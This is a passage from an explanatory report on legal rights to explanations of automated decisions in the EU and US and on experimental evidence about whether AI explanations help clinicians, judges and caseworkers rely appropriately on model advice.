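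The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right to explanation is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* implies that the rule classifying systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so nobody can claim an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027. An applicant could answer that Annex III already names credit assessment and that lawmakers chose not to postpone the right.

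Under a transitional rule, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the rule would let a private lender keep using its present scoring system indefinitely without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The lender would still have to give the explanations that the GDPR requires.

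*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 must give people enough information to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86's wording doesn't guarantee this, because an organisation could describe the system's role accurately ("the score was one of three things we considered") and still tell the person too little to find a mistake. An opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the right will have limited effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

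### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they turn people down for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, entitles these applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. Lenders generally have 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and must either include the reasons or say how to get them.

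The Senate committee that considered this requirement expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. The explanations were also meant to show applicants where their credit was weak and let them correct a lender who had relied on wrong information.

The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways for a lender to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These averages resemble the two reference points in the SHAP example, and with either one the lender's letter would list high debt and late payments as the reasons.

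The letter would be accurate, but it wouldn't say that she has to fix both her debt and her payment record. The commentary's methods were designed for scorecards in which each factor earns its own points, so that improving one always helps by a fixed amount. In the bank's model, a clean record doesn't raise her score until her debt is low, so she might pay her bills on time for a year and have the same score when she applies again.

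The commentary doesn't require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and it advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders must disclose a factor even if its connection with repayment isn't obvious. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car, which a lender must disclose as a reason but doesn't have to explain.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders can't use a model too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. It warned that post hoc explanations are approximations, which lenders must be able to validate. A 2023 circular added that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit because of what they bought, "purchasing history" is too vague a reason.

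The bureau's circulars are guidance, and it can withdraw them without changing the law. The statute requires lenders to give specific reasons, so they would still have to do so if the circulars were withdrawn. But they would have more room to argue about how specific the reasons need to be, or how closely a post hoc explanation has to match the model.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act deals with the problem the SCHUFA case raised. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The person can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. This makes it easier to contest the data, but not the formula that turned the data into a score.

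Some states have gone beyond credit. Colorado's 2024 law on AI, as first passed, covered decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It required organisations to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, say how far an AI system had contributed, and let people correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human. This combined the American practice of giving reasons with a right to contest like the one in the GDPR. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start date.

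### A secret score at sentencing

The right to contest a score was the main issue in *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His COMPAS report rated him a high risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by supervision.

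Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He couldn't check whether the score was accurate because the company kept its method secret. He also objected that the score described groups of offenders instead of him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account.

The court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records behind the score, and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to explain what other factors support the sentence. Reports must also warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as higher risk too often.

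By checking the inputs, Loomis could have corrected a wrongly recorded conviction, but he couldn't have found a fault in how COMPAS weighed his age or his past. Judges are warned to be careful, but the warnings don't give them a way to tell whether a particular score is wrong.

In the Wisconsin case, neither the defendant nor the court that relied on the score knew how the company had calculated it. Although the GDPR doesn't govern criminal sentencing, the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would have handled this secrecy better, because a company can keep its formula from competitors and still show it to a judge or an independent expert.

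### Counterfactuals as a legal answer

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, partly to avoid the legal dispute. Wachter and Mittelstadt had just argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation, and counterfactuals were a form of explanation that companies could give even if the law did not require it. A statement such as "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" is short, requires no technical knowledge and reveals little about the model. The Court's 2025 remark about how different data would have changed the result comes close to endorsing the idea for credit scores.

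Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, objected to this proposal and to American reason letters together. Both pick out a few facts and leave out the rest, and they help only if several assumptions hold:

- **People can change the fact by itself.** An applicant who finds a better-paid job to raise her income also resets her time in the job, which may lower her score.
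- **The lender can tell which change is easiest.** Rudin raised the same objection. A computer can measure how unusual a change is among past applicants, but not how hard it would be for this one.
- **The change affects only this decision.** Advice that helps with a loan might damage the person's health or family life.
- **The model stays the same.** If the bank retrains it next year, the applicant may do what the letter suggested and still be refused.

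Most of these assumptions concern getting a better decision next time, so the objections are weaker when someone wants to contest a decision already made. A person who wants to show that a late payment isn't theirs doesn't need to know how hard it would be to change their payment history. But contesting a decision also requires knowing about facts the explanation leaves out, and the company chooses which facts to mention. A lender could pick a counterfactual that is true but avoids an embarrassing factor.

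Barocas and colleagues also note that a lender would need to know more about an applicant's circumstances to give better advice, such as whether she could move house or work longer hours. But people may not want to tell a bank such things, and the bank might use the information for other purposes.

The last assumption is partly a legal problem that lawmakers could fix. A lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, such as a year. That would make the explanation more useful but expose the lender to losses if the economy changed, so few would make the promise voluntarily.

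### Knowing the reason and judging it

A person can know which facts decided their case and still not know whether those facts should have counted. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish models that people can't follow from models that people can follow but whose patterns make no sense to them. Laws that require reasons mostly address the first problem. The old car in the commentary on Regulation B is an example of the second.

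People tend to judge a reason by whether they can think of an explanation that would justify it. For example, they might accept a car's age as a reason because owners of old cars may face sudden repair bills. But that explanation may be wrong, and a pattern may be sound even if nobody can easily explain it. Selbst and Barocas therefore want organisations to document how they built a model, including what they chose to predict, which data they used and what alternatives they rejected. Such a record would have shown that the health-risk algorithm predicted cost.

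None of the rights described so far gives an individual that record. The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covers the procedure the company applied, not why the company chose it. Article 86 covers the main elements of the decision. To challenge the design of a model, a person would usually have to sue or go to a regulator.

### Checking for discrimination

Explanations given to individuals are a poor way to find discrimination. Suppose a bank refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 150 of 1,000 from another, and each refused applicant gets a letter correctly citing high debt. No single letter shows that the bank refuses one group twice as often, and collecting all 450 wouldn't show whether it has a good reason. Judging that requires the outcomes of both groups, including whether approved applicants repaid their loans.

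Explanations may not be reliable enough for this purpose even when an expert examines them. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post hoc methods can't certify that a model uses the same reasoning for different groups. An organisation can build an imitation model that looks fair and present that model's reasons as those of the real one. Popoola and Sheppard also cite research that found explanations were less accurate for demographic minorities. If so, a law that gives everyone the same right to an explanation may still leave some groups with less accurate explanations.

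A regulator or researcher needs to know which group each person belongs to in order to compare outcomes between groups, but the law can limit the collection or use of this information. Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants their race, with exceptions for purposes such as monitoring home loans. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act relaxed the European Union's restriction on using sensitive data. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The amendments extended this permission to organisations that use those systems and to other kinds of AI, where strictly necessary and under the same safeguards. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documents that the Act requires, through the authorities that supervise AI systems. These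 powers let someone other than the applicant look for a pattern of bias, even if the applicant doesn't suspect one.

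## Whether explanations improve professionals' decisions about people

Legal rights to an explanation mostly serve the person affected by a decision. Explanations are also supposed to help the doctor, judge or caseworker who makes the decision. The claim is that professionals who can see why a system gave its advice will follow good advice and reject bad advice.

### What appropriate reliance means

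*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, *under-reliance* means ignoring right advice, and *appropriate reliance* means avoiding both. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two kinds of error caused by trusting a system too much. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a *commission error*, they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. They add that rejecting an accurate score isn't always a mistake. A child-welfare worker may accept that a child is at high risk but decide against an investigation because there has just been one.

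Explanations can raise overall accuracy even when they make people rely too much on a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question for 80 of 100 patients. Without explanations, a doctor follows 68 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she is right about 78 patients. With explanations, she follows 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones, so she is right about 82. She improves only because the explanations make her more willing to agree. If the system's accuracy fell far enough, she would do worse with explanations than without them. Researchers therefore need to look separately at what people do when the advice is wrong.

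### Heat maps and a biased model

In a 2023 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined whether clinicians would notice that an AI model was biased if they reviewed its logic. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

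Researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, the participants worked in 13 states, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 to see explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some descriptions came with a model's prediction, and the explanation was a heat map of the X-ray.

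Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps marked signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
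|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps recovered about a fifth of the loss caused by the biased models, though Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with a small benefit, but not with the hope that seeing a model's reasons is enough for clinicians to catch its bias.

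Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both what an explanation is communicating and the explanation itself. A heat map makes this difficult because it contains no reasons. A clinician who sees colour on the collarbones has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that age alone shouldn't settle the diagnosis. A written explanation such as "rated high because the patient is over 80" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

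### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested explanations, including written reasons, in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. The team, which included Doshi-Velez, asked 220 American clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0). A clinician's score was the experts' most common rating of the drug the clinician chose.

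Every clinician saw five patients without advice and twelve with it. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. In one case the wrong drug was venlafaxine, a poor choice for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. A recommendation came with no explanation, a placebo explanation stating only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnostic codes, four facts from the patient's history, or prescribing rules such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

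| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without advice and averaged 0.356 with it, while the recommendations alone would have scored 0.667. Correct advice didn't help significantly. Wrong advice did a small amount of harm, with an effect of 0.16 standard deviations overall and 0.28 when it came with four facts about the patient.

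Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the statistically significant difference is between wrong advice explained with four facts and no advice. Adding the four facts to the wrong advice lowered the score by only 0.036, and the uncertainty ranges for the two scores largely overlap. The study better supports the more modest conclusion that none of the explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice.

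The clinicians were about equally confident whether the advice was right, wrong or absent. Those who said they knew machine learning extremely well found the recommendations more useful than others did, but chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who said they didn't know it at all. These clinicians also scored lower. Some people can therefore rely too much on advice while others doing the same task rely too little on the same advice.

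### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A technical fault allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study wrong advice in real decisions. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. It used hundreds of administrative records to estimate the risk that a child would be removed from home or that somebody would call about the child again. If the score for risk of removal was 18 or more, staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

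For over a year, the tool calculated some of its inputs wrongly, often by returning zero for a family's past contact with public services. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done in 11,802 cases.

The staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but shifted towards families with high scores. They also corrected for many of its errors. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated 57% of the cases where the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval to drop the case, compared with 66% of all cases with that requirement. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top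 of the scale.

The hotline gave its staff a number without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well because they could listen to the call and look up the correct records, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. An explanation that listed the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault sooner. But staff might also have trusted the list, stopped checking the records, and made more omission errors.

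The study can't show which would have happened, because nobody saw an explanation. It also compares decisions with a corrected score, not with what was best for the child. But among the families with scores of 11–15 whom staff had investigated, investigators later opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests staff had noticed real problems.

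### Predicting what defendants and borrowers will do

Judges and lenders can't check a risk score against the truth when they make a decision, because the outcome lies in the future. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, studied such predictions with online workers. They showed 1,156 people profiles of real defendants and asked how likely each was to be arrested again or miss court before trial. Another 732 people predicted whether real borrowers would repay. Each participant judged 40 cases, with payment that depended on accuracy:

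score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

Someone who gave a defendant a 30% chance of violating the terms of release would score 0.91 if the defendant complied and 0.51 if not.

Some participants saw only the profile, and others also saw a model's risk estimate. In one version, an explanation listed the facts that had raised or lowered the estimate. In another, people made their own prediction first and revised it after seeing the estimate. Green and Chen measured how far the estimate moved people:

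influence = (final prediction − prediction without the model) / (model's estimate − prediction without the model)

If someone would have said 30%, sees an estimate of 60% and answers 50%, the influence is 20/30, or about 0.67. Appropriate reliance would mean that good estimates had more influence than bad ones.

Explanations with an estimate produced better predictions than no estimate, but so did nearly every other version. People who made their own prediction before seeing the model's estimate did best with both defendants and borrowers. People in every version failed to judge accurately how good their own predictions or the model's were, and didn't adjust their reliance to the model's performance. They also responded to the estimates differently for Black and white defendants in every version, a problem Green and Chen had raised earlier in *Disparate Interactions*. *Unexpected Consequences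 of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk on this research, adds that seeing risk scores made people more averse to risk. Explaining the score doesn't address that change, because the change is in how much risk people will accept, not how they estimate it.

### Pooled results

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

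Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on which tasks people and AI should each do. However, the analysis mostly compares different experiments, so an explanation that helps radiologists and another that misleads online shoppers could average out to no effect.

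Two years later, the same team used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.35). This time, however, systems that gave explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002).

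Generative systems may explain themselves better than a heat map does. But the researchers call this finding exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and systems that explain themselves may differ in other ways, such as being more accurate. A larger gain over people working alone also doesn't prove that people relied on the AI more appropriately. If the AI is usually right, explanations that merely persuade people to follow it can produce that gain.

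### Explanations in fluent language

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for professionals in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and others saw output from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

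Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone.

Part of the advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 13. The advantage of the step-by-step format remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, they found no significant effect from the reasoning.

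Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't clearly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time, the plain diagnosis 30.6% of the time, and the first item on the list of five 80% of the time. These percentages are rough because they come from a handful of cases that differ between formats, but they suggest that the reasoning did little to reduce over-reliance. Radiologists were also about as likely to follow a diagnosis when its explanation was wrong as when it was correct.

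The experiment didn't test whether the written reasoning was faithful to what GPT-4 had computed. Faithfulness may matter less to a radiologist than to a developer. If the text mentions a mass on the left side, she can look for it on the scan, whatever led the model to its answer. She is then using the explanation as an argument about the patient, and its value depends on whether she checks it.

### The "false hope" argument

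Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam had warned against depending on explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Their objection is to using current methods to justify decisions about individual patients, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A bright patch on a heat map of a lung could reflect a sign of pneumonia or something irrelevant in the same place.
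2. Clinicians have to guess which, and tend to assume that the model saw what they would have seen.
3. Post hoc explanations may also be wrong about a particular case, as Rudin had argued.
4. An explanation can therefore reassure a clinician without giving good grounds for trusting the prediction.
5. Hospitals should depend instead on thorough testing of the model, including on patients from other places.

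The X-ray experiment is even less encouraging. Ghassemi and colleagues worried about heat maps that highlight a plausible part of the image, but the biased models' heat maps highlighted the wrong parts, and clinicians still followed the predictions. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on medical decision support, adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause, and that for some conditions experts don't agree on a right answer to compare the explanation with.

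The argument is weakest in proposing testing as the alternative, since testing can also miss faults, as it did with the health-risk algorithm that predicted cost. The argument is also limited to current methods, and its first step applies mainly to heat maps. Unlike a heat map, step-by-step text names what the model supposedly found, although the claim may be false.

One reply, which Ghassemi and colleagues accept, is that explanations are more useful for debugging and audit. A developer can examine hundreds of heat maps and notice that a model keeps marking bones, whereas a clinician sees one patient at a time and has a diagnosis to make. The developer also doesn't need every explanation to be right, since a repeated oddity is enough to justify a proper test. Explanations that highlighted the word "Posting" exposed a faulty text classifier in this way. But a hospital that relies on this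 defence needs someone whose job includes examining the explanations for such patterns.

Another approach is to change when professionals see the advice. Green and Chen's participants did best when they made their own prediction first, and people estimating apartment prices in an earlier experiment also caught more of the model's mistakes that way. Someone who has already formed a view can compare it with the advice. The evidence comes from lay people, though, and making a judgment first takes time that an emergency doctor may not have.

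A system can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Withholding advice reduced the harm from over-reliance, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses, with some errors added for realism, to decide which predictions to withhold, whereas a hospital would have to rely on the system's own estimate of when it was likely to be wrong.

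### How close the tests come to practice

On Doshi-Velez and Kim's scale, most of these studies are simplified application-grounded tests.

| Study | Participants and task | Level | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians, written cases with X-rays | Application-grounded, simplified | No significant protection from biased models |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Mostly psychiatrists, invented patients | Application-grounded, simplified | No protection from wrong advice |
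| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists, published cases | Application-grounded, simplified | Higher accuracy, but wrong advice followed about as often |
| Green and Chen | Online workers, records of real people | Human-grounded | Reliance still not matched to the model's accuracy |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline staff, real calls | Real users and task, but no explanation | Not tested |

Written cases leave out much of what a professional would notice. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* lists skin changes, unusual responses and visible distress among the signs an artificial case can't reproduce, and reports that some participants probably rushed. Such signs would often reveal that advice is wrong, as the phone calls seem to have done at the hotline. Written cases may therefore exaggerate over-reliance, but they may also understate it, because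 participants know researchers are watching and have no queue of other patients.

Wrong advice is also unusually common in experiments. Jacobs and colleagues made a third of the recommendations wrong and told clinicians that each came from a different model, to keep them from forming a general view of the advice's accuracy. Hospital staff use one system for months, so they may learn its weak points or stop checking its advice because it is nearly always right.

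Researchers can make studies more realistic without endangering anyone. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined mannequins in a simulated intensive-care room, with a researcher playing the nurse. They prescribed treatment for six simulated patients with sepsis after seeing safe or unsafe AI advice. Researchers can also study real cases if they don't deliberately introduce errors. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings. The trial tested only the score, but a similar one could add an explanation to the score in randomly chosen cases.

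Such tests remain uncommon. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 274 papers on healthcare applications in detail and kept 82. They rejected 84 papers that contained no user study and 18 whose participants lacked relevant knowledge. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

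### Time, expertise and the size of the gap

Time, expertise and the severity of the gap, three of the factors that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, might explain why the results are so mixed, but the experiments weren't designed to test this.

In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, studies with experts and studies with non-experts had the same average result (*g* = −0.23), but results differed depending on whether people were better at the task than the AI. In one experiment they cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who know a task well can probably tell when advice is wrong. Those who don't may overrule good advice, and an explanation can't easily give them the knowledge they lack.

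The evidence on how time affects the use of explanations is indirect, because none of the main experiments gave the same explanation to people with different amounts of time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure increased over-reliance, and the hotline staff they studied had time to look up records. The step-by-step explanations that helped radiologists averaged 189 words, which is manageable for a hard scan but perhaps not for every patient on a ward.

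Whether professionals notice a model's fault seems to depend more on where the fault lies than on how severe it is. Clinicians missed a severe fault in the biased X-ray models even when a heat map pointed to it. Some of the hotline's scores were also badly wrong, but staff noticed without any explanation. They investigated families at the highest true risk about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. The hotline tool had lost facts that staff could find elsewhere, whereas the X-ray models had misused facts, and the only sign of this was a coloured patch over a bone on the heat map.
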